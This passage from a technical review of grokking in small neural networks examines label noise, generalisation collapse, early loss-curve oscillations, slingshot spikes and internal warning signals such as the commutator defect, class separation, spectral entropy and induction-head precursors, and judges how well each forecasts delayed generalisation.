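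Wrong labels also distort the gap. Suppose 20% of the training labels are wrong, and the network can recognise all ten categories but has not memorised any of the errors. It minimises its training loss by giving the true category a probability of 0.8 and each of the other nine about 0.022. Its training loss is then 0.94 nats, but its loss on correctly labelled test images is only 0.22, so the gap is −0.72. As the network memorises the wrong labels, its training loss falls towards zero, its test loss rises, and the gap becomes positive. The absolute value used by the gap account would therefore fall from 0.72 to zero and then rise, which adds a turning point caused by overfitting rather than by the start of generalisation.

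This pattern is easier to distinguish from grokking in the accuracy curves. A network with epoch-wise double descent does well on test examples early in training, before it has memorised the wrong labels. In grokking on modular arithmetic, test accuracy stays close to chance until it rises late in training.

### Collapse after grokking

All these classifications assume that a network that has generalised will keep generalising. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about one million, and had fallen to 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this fall in test accuracy "anti-grokking", but Tian and colleagues use the term for runs that never grok.

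The label for this run depends on when the experimenter stops training. At step 100,000 the run looks like memorisation, at one million it looks like successful grokking, and at ten million it again has perfect training accuracy and much lower test accuracy. The full curves distinguish the state at step 100,000 from the state at ten million, but a single checkpoint doesn't.

Once the network has generalised, the gap stays narrow until test performance begins to deteriorate, so the gap can reveal the collapse only after it has started. Ungrokking widens the gap in the same way, but the experimenter can distinguish the two from the training record because ungrokking follows a cut in the training data, while this collapse occurred on the original data.

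The weight norm does not distinguish these phases either. In the run without weight decay, it increased throughout, both while the network was learning to generalise and while it was losing that ability. In a comparison run with a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dropped slightly from its peak and then stayed near it for a long time.

Prakash and Martin found a clearer difference in the weight matrices. For each layer, they multiplied the weight matrix by its transpose and calculated the eigenvalues of the product, which show how strongly the layer's weights are correlated. They fitted a power law to the largest eigenvalues. A smaller exponent, α, means a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. The average α was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at peak test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse, so it distinguishes the state before grokking from the state after the collapse, even though their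 accuracies are similar.

A second indicator, the number of "correlation traps", is less consistent. These are unusually large eigenvalues that the researchers looked for after shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. They write that no traps appeared before the collapse, but for training without weight decay, one of their tables lists an average of one trap per layer at peak accuracy. Traps also appeared late in the run with weight decay, which did not collapse.

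It is also unclear how far the MNIST result applies to other cases of grokking. The network began with weights eight times their usual size and had only 1,000 training images, almost the same setup that produced Chou and colleagues' suspected artefact. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) also reports a collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition, but α rose above 2 during that collapse instead of falling below it. A threshold calibrated on the MNIST network would therefore give the wrong result for the transformer.

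### Which types the curves can separate

How much the curves can settle depends on whether the observer has only the gap or the full training and test curves.

| Runs to tell apart | From the gap alone | From the loss and accuracy curves | Useful extra evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and confusion | no | yes | – |
| Memorisation and grokking | only once the gap closes | only once test performance improves | a longer run |
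| Progression and grokking | no | yes, from training accuracy | weight norm, if training includes weight decay |
| Epoch-wise double descent and grokking | not reliably | yes, from early test accuracy | share of wrong labels |
| MNIST case and grokking on algorithmic tasks | no | no | probe accuracy, critical dimension |
| Before grokking and after a collapse | only with the full history | only with the full history | α of the weight matrices |

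A gap that rises and falls is compatible with grokking, progression, double descent and the MNIST case. The three phases in the gap account could therefore fit several types of run, even if their timing were correct. Plotting the training and test curves separately distinguishes some of these cases without extra measurements, because calculating the gap already requires both losses.

Flat curves also cannot show what a network is doing. Nanda and colleagues found the circuit-formation stage, during which the curves are flat, by taking measurements inside the network.

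Internal measurements require saved checkpoints and some extra computation. Chou and colleagues needed about one minute per checkpoint to calculate the critical dimension and related measures, or roughly three processor-hours for a run with 200 checkpoints. They still used the finished accuracy curve to draw the phase boundaries in their plots. They mark the start of grokking where test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum and the end where it passes 95%, and that maximum isn't known during the run.

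## Can the first steps of the loss curve predict whether grokking will come?

The main attempt to forecast grokking from the start of a learning curve is *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* by Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues. They used only the training loss, not the gap between training and test loss. They propose that certain oscillations in the first few hundred steps are a sign that the network will generalise thousands of steps later. If this works, a researcher searching for good settings can stop unpromising runs early and save most of the compute those runs would have used.

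### Measuring the oscillations

Notsawo and colleagues call their measure the spectral signature of the training loss. The version they plot is the Hjorth activity, which comes from the analysis of brain waves. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. Remove the slow trend from the loss, so that the remainder swings around zero.
2. Apply the Fourier transform, which rewrites the remainder as a sum of waves of different frequencies and gives the power of each wave.
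3. Add up the power over all frequencies.

The table applies step 1 to two invented series, both with a trend that falls by 0.5 nats per measurement.

| Measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oscillating loss | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
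| Remainder | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The smooth series has no remainder, so its activity is 0. The remainder of the oscillating series is a single wave that repeats every four measurements, so all its power is at that frequency, and the total is 0.02. By Parseval's theorem, this equals the average of the squared remainders, (4 × 0.2²)/8. The Fourier transform therefore helps separate slow components from fast ones, but the final sum is just the variance of whatever remains.

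The result depends heavily on how the experimenter removes the trend. Suppose a third loss starts at 4.0 and halves at every measurement, without any oscillation. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line leaves a bend with an activity of 0.46, 23 times that of the oscillating series. Real losses also bend sharply early in training, as they drop from around chance level towards zero.

Notsawo and colleagues remove the trend with a filter but don't give its cutoff frequency. They call it a low-pass filter, which normally keeps slow components and removes fast ones, and their abstract describes the signature as the strength of the low-frequency components. Depending on the cutoff, the activity could partly measure how quickly the network learned its training set.

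### The experiment

Notsawo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, about the same size as Power and colleagues', on addition modulo 97 and on combining permutations of five elements. They tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they calculated the activity over the first 400 steps and recorded the validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. They plotted both as heat maps, with weight decay on one axis and learning rate on the other, and observed that the two maps looked similar. They found the same resemblance for other training set sizes.

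An early forecast could come long before grokking. In one run on half the addition table, the network fitted its training set before step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000. A correct forecast at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before generalisation, after 4% of the 10,000 steps allotted for training.

It is less clear what the forecast should be. Notsawo and colleagues write in their abstract that oscillations mean grokking can be expected, but they also report that large learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking, and that generalisation was most common with small learning rates and small weight decay. They add that either a positive or a negative correlation with generalisation "could potentially be informative". They don't give the direction or the threshold that a working rule would need.

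### When a run counts as a failure

To decide when a run has failed, Notsawo and colleagues fitted a power law to runs with settings that were known to work. It gives the step t₄ at which validation accuracy first reaches 100%, as a function of the share r of the data used for training:

t₄(r) = a·r^(−γ) + b

For addition, γ = 7.73, a = 1.09 × 10¹⁵ and b = 1,442.63. For permutations, γ = 1.18, a = 1.85 × 10⁶ and b = 0. These constants give sensible times only if r is a percentage.

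| Share of data used for training | Predicted t₄, addition | Predicted t₄, permutations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97,000 | 54,000 |
| 30% | 5,600 | 33,000 |
| 50% | 1,520 | 18,300 |
| 80% | 1,440 | 10,500 |

They stop runs with other settings 1,000 steps after the predicted time. They acknowledge that a stopped run might have generalised later, and that the law does not hold for very small training sets.

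In their own example, with half the addition table, the rule stops training at about step 2,500. The run described above generalised at about step 7,000, so the rule would have stopped it too early. The law depends only on the share of data, but the delay also depends on the learning rate and weight decay, which the experiment varied.

The fixed budget of 10,000 steps avoids this error, but by the same law it is too short for addition with 20% of the data, and for permutations even with 80%. Some runs that look like failures at step 10,000 may therefore just be slow.

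### Are the oscillations slingshots?

Notsawo and colleagues based their idea partly on the slingshot effect. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues describe it as a cycle that begins after a network has fitted its training set. The last layer's weights grow rapidly while the training loss stays low. Then the loss spikes, the network misclassifies some training examples, and weight growth levels off. Test accuracy often jumps at this point, and the cycle can repeat many times.

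Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots with Adam and similar optimisers, but not with ordinary gradient descent. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size plus a small constant, ε, so it can take large steps even when the gradients are tiny. When the researchers raised ε to 0.00001 on modular division, the slingshots disappeared and the network had not generalised after 500,000 updates. They concluded that without explicit regularisation, grokking happens almost only at the onset of slingshots.

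However, slingshots typically appear long after a network reaches perfect training accuracy. In Notsawo and colleagues' example run, the 400-step window ended little more than 100 steps after that point.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces slingshots to rounding errors. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the logit of the correct answer exceeds the others by about 16, the computer rounds its gradient to exactly zero. The gradients of the wrong answers remain slightly above zero, and the imbalance makes the weights drift. Eventually some examples fall back below the threshold, and the gradient for their correct answers returns. Adam has adjusted to tiny gradients by then, so it takes a huge step, and the loss spikes. Calculating the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes.

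A lead of 16 corresponds to a training loss of about 0.0000001 nats. A network that has only just fitted its training set is unlikely to have reached a loss that low by step 400.

Liu, Cao and colleagues also trained a narrow network that had both early oscillations and late spikes. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic removed the late spikes but not the early oscillations, which they attribute to the "edge of stability". Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable and starts to overshoot when the curvature of the loss reaches about 2/η, and Adam has a similar limit. The early oscillations that Notsawo and colleagues measured probably have this cause, in which case they depend directly on the learning rate and are not small slingshots.

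### Does grokking need slingshots?

Later experiments show that grokking does not require slingshots. Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked with weight decay and without slingshots. Notsawo and colleagues limited the size of the gradients, which made the spikes smaller and slowed generalisation but did not prevent it. Thilak and colleagues also found that their network could generalise without a clear slingshot effect if they used weight decay or normalised the last layer.

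Slingshots can even do harm. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrote the loss calculation to avoid the rounding error, and the spikes disappeared. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks trained with the new calculation grokked faster for all five random seeds and ended with an average test accuracy of 100%, compared with 94% for the standard calculation. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, a spike around step 1,250 cut the standard network's test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected network's accuracy rose to 85%.

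In other settings without weight decay, the spikes seem to help. Liu, Cao and colleagues saw test accuracy on modular division rise with each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a slingshot moves the network out of a state in which rounding has eliminated the gradients it needs. Barron and colleagues argue that the effect depends on what else controls the size of the weights. If the network normalises its features before the output layer and has no weight decay, each spike enlarges the weights. Later updates are then smaller relative to the weights, as if the learning rate had been reduced.

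A spike is therefore an unreliable sign of grokking even late in training, so there is little reason to expect oscillations in the first 400 steps to predict it.

### How good is the classifier?

Notsawo and colleagues do not report how often their method is right, how many failed runs it would wrongly flag, or how it performs on settings held out from the analysis. They also do not show how much the activity varies between random seeds. Their evidence consists of heat maps and scatter plots, which readers have to compare by eye.

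The two maps could resemble each other even if the oscillations added no information, because learning rate and weight decay affect both. Suppose an experimenter trains 50 networks with a small learning rate, of which 45 generalise, and 50 with a large one, of which 5 do. If the learning rate also determines the activity, a rule based on activity can be right for 90 of the 100 networks, but a rule based on the learning rate can be right just as often, and the experimenter knows the learning rate before training starts.

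A run's settings are a strong alternative to the early loss curve for predicting grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) predicts the time of grokking from network width, the share of data used for training, learning rate and weight decay. When tested on values of one setting that were left out of the fit, its formula still explained 67–76% of the variation, with a typical error of a factor of about 1.5. Differences between random seeds accounted for only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time.

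An early signal would be most useful near the border between success and failure, where the same study found that chance can decide whether a network groks within 150,000 steps. A proper test would fix the settings near that border, change only the seed, and check whether the activity at step 400 separates the successes from the failures. The grid of settings in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* can't be used for this test.

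The method also counts every run that generalises as grokking, even when there is no delay. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 113, networks trained on at least 60% of the addition table generalised immediately. Correct predictions for such runs would count as successful forecasts of grokking, although there was no delay to predict and the validation curve alone would have shown the outcome early. The method is better described as a possible predictor of generalisation within 10,000 steps.

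*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, as it included the oscillation measure as a baseline in a study of 466 grokking runs. But Howe gives no separate score for the measure, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the original result. Under Howe's scoring rules, a forecaster testing it would have to choose the threshold on one group of runs and keep false alarms to at most 5%, with at least five failed runs in every group used for fitting or testing. Howe also separates runs that ran out of time from runs in which something blocks the ability from forming.

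### Does training efficiency change when a network groks?

In *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026) looked for grokking in a different curve, efficiency, which they defined as the average of training and test accuracy divided by all the energy used so far. They trained a small fully connected network on addition modulo 113 and an image classifier on MNIST, each in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic.

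In runs of up to 20,000 epochs, adding very large constants to the loss triggered grokking an average of 39 to 77 epochs later, depending on the network and precision. The efficiency curves kept falling smoothly, with no appreciable rise at the transition. In runs of up to 500 epochs, the intervention produced no grokking, and efficiency also fell smoothly.

Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher suggest that by the time a network groks, it has used so much energy that the gain in accuracy hardly affects efficiency, but their own mathematics doesn't fully support this. They prove that efficiency falls only if energy grows by at least the same percentage as accuracy. For the 16-bit network on addition, the intervention began at epoch 12,287 on average and grokking came at epoch 12,329. If every epoch uses the same energy, the total grew by only 0.3% between those epochs. If training accuracy was already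 100% and test accuracy rose from 1% to 100%, efficiency should have almost doubled.

The rise may have been too small to see at the scale of the plots. If one epoch's energy is the unit, efficiency would rise from about 0.00004 to 0.00008. That increase is less than 1% of the efficiency at epoch 50, which is 0.0064 for an accuracy of 0.32. A logarithmic scale, or a measure that uses only recent energy, might show the transition clearly.

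A network may have been able to pass the addition test by memorising. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher used 100,000 pairs, with 60% for training, but there are only 12,769 different pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. If they drew the pairs at random from that range, about 99% of the test pairs would also have been in the training set.

This experiment could not test whether the early loss curve predicts grokking, even with better plots and data. Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher chose the epoch of the intervention at random, so the timing of the grokking it triggered did not depend on the earlier part of the curve.

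## Do loss curves warn earlier than signals from inside the network?

In the most direct comparison so far, Howe found that a signal from inside small language models gave about 20 times as much warning of an ability as the training loss did. Researchers already knew the precursor of that ability. The answer is less settled for grokking, because studies usually measure how early internal signals appear relative to the rise in test accuracy, and test loss can start to fall before accuracy changes. A signal that appears long before accuracy rises may therefore not appear before test loss falls.

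### How to score a warning

Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, because a rule that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead. Other rules raise few false alarms but rarely give early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for broad misbehaviour that can appear when developers train a language model further. The monitor raised false alarms at only 2% of checkpoints, but its median lead was 0 steps. Of its 24 alarms, 4 came before the event, 16 at the same checkpoint and 4 afterwards.

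Howe also requires an absolute criterion for the event, such as a fixed accuracy, because a criterion like "half of this run's maximum" can shift when one late measurement is unusually high. An alarm after the event gets no credit for lead. The score must combine the lead with a rank correlation, because a rule that goes off at the moment of the event can have a perfect correlation and no lead. The rank correlation is 1 if the runs raise the alarm in the same order as they reach the event.

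A forecast should also come with an interval that contains the event at the stated rate. Howe uses split-conformal prediction for this. The forecaster makes forecasts for one group of runs, records how far each one misses, and chooses a margin that covers 90% of the misses. The same margin should then cover about 90% of new runs if they resemble the first group. In a blind test, the forecaster fixes every constant before training new runs, then scores them once.

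Small samples limit what such tests can show. A rule with an actual false-alarm rate of 26% still has a 5% chance of raising no alarm in ten negative runs.

### A signal made from the losses of single examples

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, built a warning signal from the losses of 100 training examples in a modular addition task. They kept 19 points of the distribution of these losses rather than averaging them into a single training loss.

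For each short window of training, they fitted a linear rule for how these 19 numbers change from step to step. The residual is the part of the change that the rule does not capture. A large residual suggests that the network's outputs are reorganising. They tested three alarm rules on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
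|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

With the middle rule, 4 of 10 alarms were correct, modestly better than the 5 in 17 an observer would get right by predicting success for every run. The lead is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and caught none of the grokking runs in time.

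The residual did rank the runs well, with a grokking run scoring higher than a non-grokking one about 93% of the time. But the runs also differed in weight decay, so someone who knew the settings might have told them apart without any signal. The individual losses seem to contain some information about a coming transition, but the study did not find a stable threshold for using it.

### The commutator defect

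If a network takes a training step on one batch of examples, A, and then a step on another, B, it usually ends up with slightly different weights than if it had taken them in the opposite order. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, uses this difference as a warning signal called the commutator defect:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after taking the steps in each order, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and η is the step size. If the gradients did not change with the weights, the order would make no difference and D would be zero.

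Suppose a single weight θ starts at 0 and the learning rate η is 0.1. The loss on A is ½(θ − 1)² and the loss on B is 1.5(θ + 1)², so their gradients at 0 are −1 and 3. A step on A followed by a step on B moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.23. The reverse order moves it to −0.3 and then to −0.17. The end points are 0.06 apart and the initial step lengths are 0.1 and 0.3, so D = 0.06/(0.1 × 0.3) = 2.

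The defect can also rise without an increase in curvature. If both gradients in the example were half as large and the curvature stayed the same, D would be 4. Gradients shrink when a network fits its training set, so part of a rise could come from memorisation. With cross-entropy, the curvature tends to shrink too, which makes the size of this effect hard to judge.

Xu trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97. Four grokked, but a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab never did. Xu counts a warning when the defect exceeds both ten times its early baseline and an absolute value of 20. In all 12 runs that grokked, the warning came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with an average lead of 1,117 steps.

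The two operations that never grokked provide a test for false alarms. Their defect rose to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, with a maximum of 47, easily passing the tenfold test. The full alarm also requires the defect to exceed 20, and Xu does not give the baselines needed to check this. A 47-fold rise would exceed 20 from a baseline above 0.43, and a 30-fold rise from one above 0.67. Xu does not report a false-alarm rate either, but acknowledges that a rising defect cannot show in advance which operations will grok.

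The defect in grokking runs rose at least 513-fold, so a threshold of 100 times the baseline would have separated the two groups perfectly. But that threshold comes from looking at finished runs, and it would give a later warning than the tenfold threshold. An absolute threshold would not carry over between settings, because the largest defect was about 10,000 at low learning rates and only 20 to 60 at high ones.

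### Long leads that do not time the event

Xu then tried the same alarm on two other tasks in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026). In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it outputs the nesting depth at each position in a string of brackets. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, and did not go off in the other. It also went off before grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked, according to the run-by-run table, although the number given elsewhere in the text is 14.

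At the slowest learning rates, the alarm's lead was 95–97% of the steps from the start of training to grokking, mostly because the alarm went off soon after training started. In three Dyck runs with a learning rate of 0.001, it went off at step 200, and the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In two SCAN runs with identical settings, it went off at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

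Xu fits a power law between the lead, which is the grokking step minus the alarm step, and the grokking step itself. The R² (the share of variance explained) is 0.99 for SCAN. When alarms come early, the lead nearly equals the grokking step, so a close fit is almost guaranteed. The fit also doesn't help an observer who sees only the alarm.

The lead also depends heavily on the definition of grokking. In one Dyck run with a high learning rate, the alarm went off at step 900. Accuracy first passed 98% at the same step, so the lead is 0 steps if grokking means passing 98% once. If accuracy must stay above 98% for three evaluations in a row, grokking came at step 11,900 and the lead is 11,000 steps.

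Xu reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but that figure counts the controls that grokked, not those in which the alarm went off. The earlier modular arithmetic experiments suggest that the alarm might have gone off, since their runs without weight decay showed comparable growth in the defect and did not generalise.

### Separation between classes

*ILDR* takes its signal from the network's second-to-last layer, the list of numbers from which the final layer calculates the answer. It groups held-out examples by their correct answer and finds the centre of each group. The inter/intra-class distance ratio is then

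ILDR = mean squared distance between centres / mean squared distance of examples from their own centre

Suppose that at step 3,000 the first quantity is 4 and the second is 16, so the ratio is 0.25. The alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times that value, or 0.625. If the groups tighten until the second quantity is 6.25, the ratio rises to 0.64 and sets off the alarm, even though the centres have not moved apart.

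In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95%, with an average lead of 950. An alarm based on a falling weight norm came 450 steps too late on average. The lead disappeared with more training data. It was 3,400 steps when the network trained on 20% of the multiplication table, but at 40% the alarm came 500 steps late, and at 50% it coincided with grokking. The 40% network grokked at step 3,000, when the method takes its baseline, so no alarm could have come in time.

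An alarm also gave little indication of how much longer the network needed to grok. In a separate set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%. In three runs, Golwala also cut the learning rate to a tenth when the alarm went off, and two of them did not grok within 20,000 steps. The study has no runs that failed to grok without such interventions, so the alarm's false-alarm rate is unknown.

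*ILDR* also measures the ratio's lead only against accuracy, not against loss curves. Calculating the ratio requires labelled held-out examples, and anyone who has those can calculate the test loss too. In the simple model of two competing circuits, the test loss had fallen most of the way before the network's answer changed, so it might have given a similar warning in these runs.

### Spectral entropy

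*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* uses the same layer but ignores the classes. It measures whether the layer's activity varies in many directions or only a few. If p_k is the share of the variance in direction k, and there are d directions, the normalised entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d

H is 1 if every direction has an equal share of the variance and 0 if one direction has all of it. In the study's 128-dimensional networks, H started at about 0.78, which corresponds to an even spread over about 44 directions. It had fallen to an average of 0.609, or about 19 directions, by the time the networks grokked.

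In ten runs on addition modulo 97, a rapid fall in entropy preceded grokking every time, by an average of 1,020 steps. Entropy at the moment of grokking averaged 0.609 and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs. The study describes 0.609 as a threshold that every run crosses before it generalises, but a run whose entropy had fallen steadily to 0.654 when it grokked would not yet have crossed it.

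The remaining time until grokking roughly follows a power law:

remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.70, the formula predicts grokking in about 4,700 steps. It explains about half the variance in the remaining time (R² = 0.543). Its 95% interval is about 6,000 steps in either direction, so grokking could come at once or after more than 10,000 steps. The study also reports an average error of 3.2% just before grokking in held-out runs, but this is a percentage of the whole time to grokking. For an average run, that is an error of about 460 steps when only one step remains.

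The entropy predicted the remaining time better than the weight norm did. The only baseline that measured fit to the training data was the training error rate, which did worse than always guessing the average. Training accuracy reaches 100% within about 500 steps and stays there, so the error rate could hardly have done better. The comparison did not include the test loss.

Entropy can also collapse in a network that never groks. In a multilayer perceptron trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

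| Signal | Typical grokking step | Lead (steps) | Negative runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual of individual losses | 3,400 | 1,068 (median) | alarm in 6 of 12 |
| Commutator defect, modular arithmetic | 1,900–3,400 | 1,117 (mean) | tenfold test passed, full alarm rate not given |
| ILDR, multiplication | 4,200–5,900 | 950 (mean) | none without intervention |
| Spectral entropy, rapid fall | 14,360 | 1,020 (mean) | low entropy in one perceptron |

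The signal calculated from individual losses had about the same lead as the other three. This comparison is rough because the tasks, settings and definitions of grokking differ, but it gives no reason to think that internal signals warn earlier than every signal that can be calculated from the losses.

### What happened when Howe tested grokking forecasts

Howe tested forecasts more strictly on 466 grokking runs, using transformers trained on modular arithmetic and multilayer perceptrons trained on MNIST. In some runs, interventions such as holding the weight norm fixed changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of about 100.

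On MNIST, a forecaster that combined several internal measurements had a median lead of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds, or 60% of the grokking delay. It raised no alarms in runs where the network had learned the wrong structure. When Howe calibrated forecasters on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions, an alarm based on the weight norm gave no lead. The combined forecaster also failed, because it relied on the norm to suppress false alarms.

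A simpler probe of what the network's features contained kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps but was more prone to false alarms. As a compromise, Howe accepted the probe's alarm only when the weight norm was in a range that earlier experiments had shown to allow generalisation, which kept a lead of 12,400 steps.

Other forecasters failed when tested. On modular arithmetic, none could keep false alarms to 5%, because some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before grokking. A probe that needed no labels had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation, but it raised false alarms in fresh runs and mostly detected the interventions. Thresholds fitted on one of the two domains did not work on the other.

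### Forecasting when a model learns to copy

Howe then moved to language models and a single ability, copying repeated text. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes the circuit behind this ability, the induction head, as performing a match-and-copy operation. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier "Ada" and predicts the word that followed it, "Lovelace". Singh and colleagues note that induction heads appear in large transformers at about the same time as a marked change in the loss.

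An induction head has a known precursor, a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which makes information about each symbol available at the next position. Without this information, the circuit cannot find the positions immediately after "Ada".

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an invented language with repeated passages. The event was the point at which copying improved a model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. It came between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

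| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 |
| Early, gradual improvement in copying | −0.03 | not given |

The training loss ranked the 30 runs as well as the precursor did, but its alarm came only 50 steps before the event, and in at least one run it came 25 steps after. It was this late even though Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight, which gave it an unfair advantage. This is probably because learning to copy makes the loss drop, so the threshold detects the early part of the event itself, whereas the previous-token head forms before copying is possible.

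Howe tested only one feature of one curve, and did not test the slope of the training loss, the test loss or the gap between them. None of the studies of internal signals described here tested the gap account's four measures (peak height, inflection point, area and length), so the results don't refute those measures directly. But they show that a high correlation between some feature of the loss and the time of an event would not be enough to support the measures.

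Howe predicted that the event would occur 975 steps after the alarm and used 15 of the runs to set a margin around that forecast. The resulting intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. Without the alarm, an interval covering the full range of event times would be 1,750 steps wide.

### Blocked runs and the trap language

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten saw the same language without repeated passages, so they had no reason to learn copying. The other five had only one layer, too few to build an induction head. The precursor alarm did not go off in any of them.

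This result was partly luck, because in the chosen language the next symbol depended only on the current one, so knowing the symbol before that was useless unless passages repeated. Howe had expected the precursor to form in the models without repetition too, which would have caused false alarms.

Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the previous symbol also helped to predict the next one, so previous-token heads were useful whether or not the model could learn to copy. The precursor alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. It had detected a real previous-token head in each run, but such a head no longer predicted copying.

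The repaired rule raises an alarm only when the same evaluation shows both a previous-token head and some early improvement in copying. Early improvement alone also gave transient false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of the trap language or in the ten models trained without repetition in the original language. In ten trap-language runs where copying did emerge, the alarms came in exactly the same order as the emergence of copying, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

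Across all the experiments, the appropriate version of the alarm raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. If these runs are treated as a random sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. The larger uncertainty is whether the combined rule would fail on another kind of language as badly as the first rule failed on the trap.

### Blind tests and a rule that broke

Before the trap experiment, Howe froze the original rule and tested it on two new configurations. One had a wider model and fewer repetitions, and the other used a different language of the same general type. A third test used a new learning rate and a revised rule.

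| Test | Rule | Events inside the interval | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, fewer repetitions | fixed number of steps | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 |
| New language | fixed number of steps | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 987.5 |
| New learning rate | proportional | 5 of 5 | 0 | not given |

Howe revised the rule because the fixed offset of 975 steps worked only when training kept roughly the same pace. Halving the learning rate made the time between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In 80 runs with various settings, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event (median 84.3%). The revised rule therefore predicts the event at 1.19 times the alarm step, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times.

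The proportional rule is more general but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts the event at about step 6,545, with an interval from 6,105 to 7,480. This interval is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 for the original rule, and is not much narrower than the 1,750-step range of all event times at the original settings. Howe has no tested explanation for why the fraction is so constant.

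### The same precursor in public models

Howe also checked saved checkpoints from five training runs in the Pythia family, with models of 70 million to 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens (units of text), the previous-token score had reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline, but copying improved predictions by only 0.022 nats. At the next measurement, around 2.1 billion tokens, the improvement had risen to 9.7 nats.

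The precursor came before the best loss threshold in four of the five Pythia runs. The loss still did better than Howe had predicted, and warned of the transition one checkpoint ahead. With so few checkpoints around the transition, it is hard to compare exactly how early each signal came.

The precursor also appeared before copying in two generations of OLMo, a model family from the research institute AllenAI. In the first, the precursor had formed at 8 billion tokens, and copying passed the 2-nat criterion by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the precursor was present at 1 billion tokens, when copying gave no advantage, and the model could copy by the next reported checkpoint, at 21 billion.

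All five Pythia runs acquired copying at the same checkpoint, so they could not show whether the precursor predicts differences between runs. The Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied included ten seeds per model size. Those runs could show whether an earlier precursor goes with an earlier event, though the spacing of the checkpoints would limit the test. Howe therefore goes too far in claiming that public checkpoints provide only one run per configuration and so cannot test this at all.

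### Knowing what to look for

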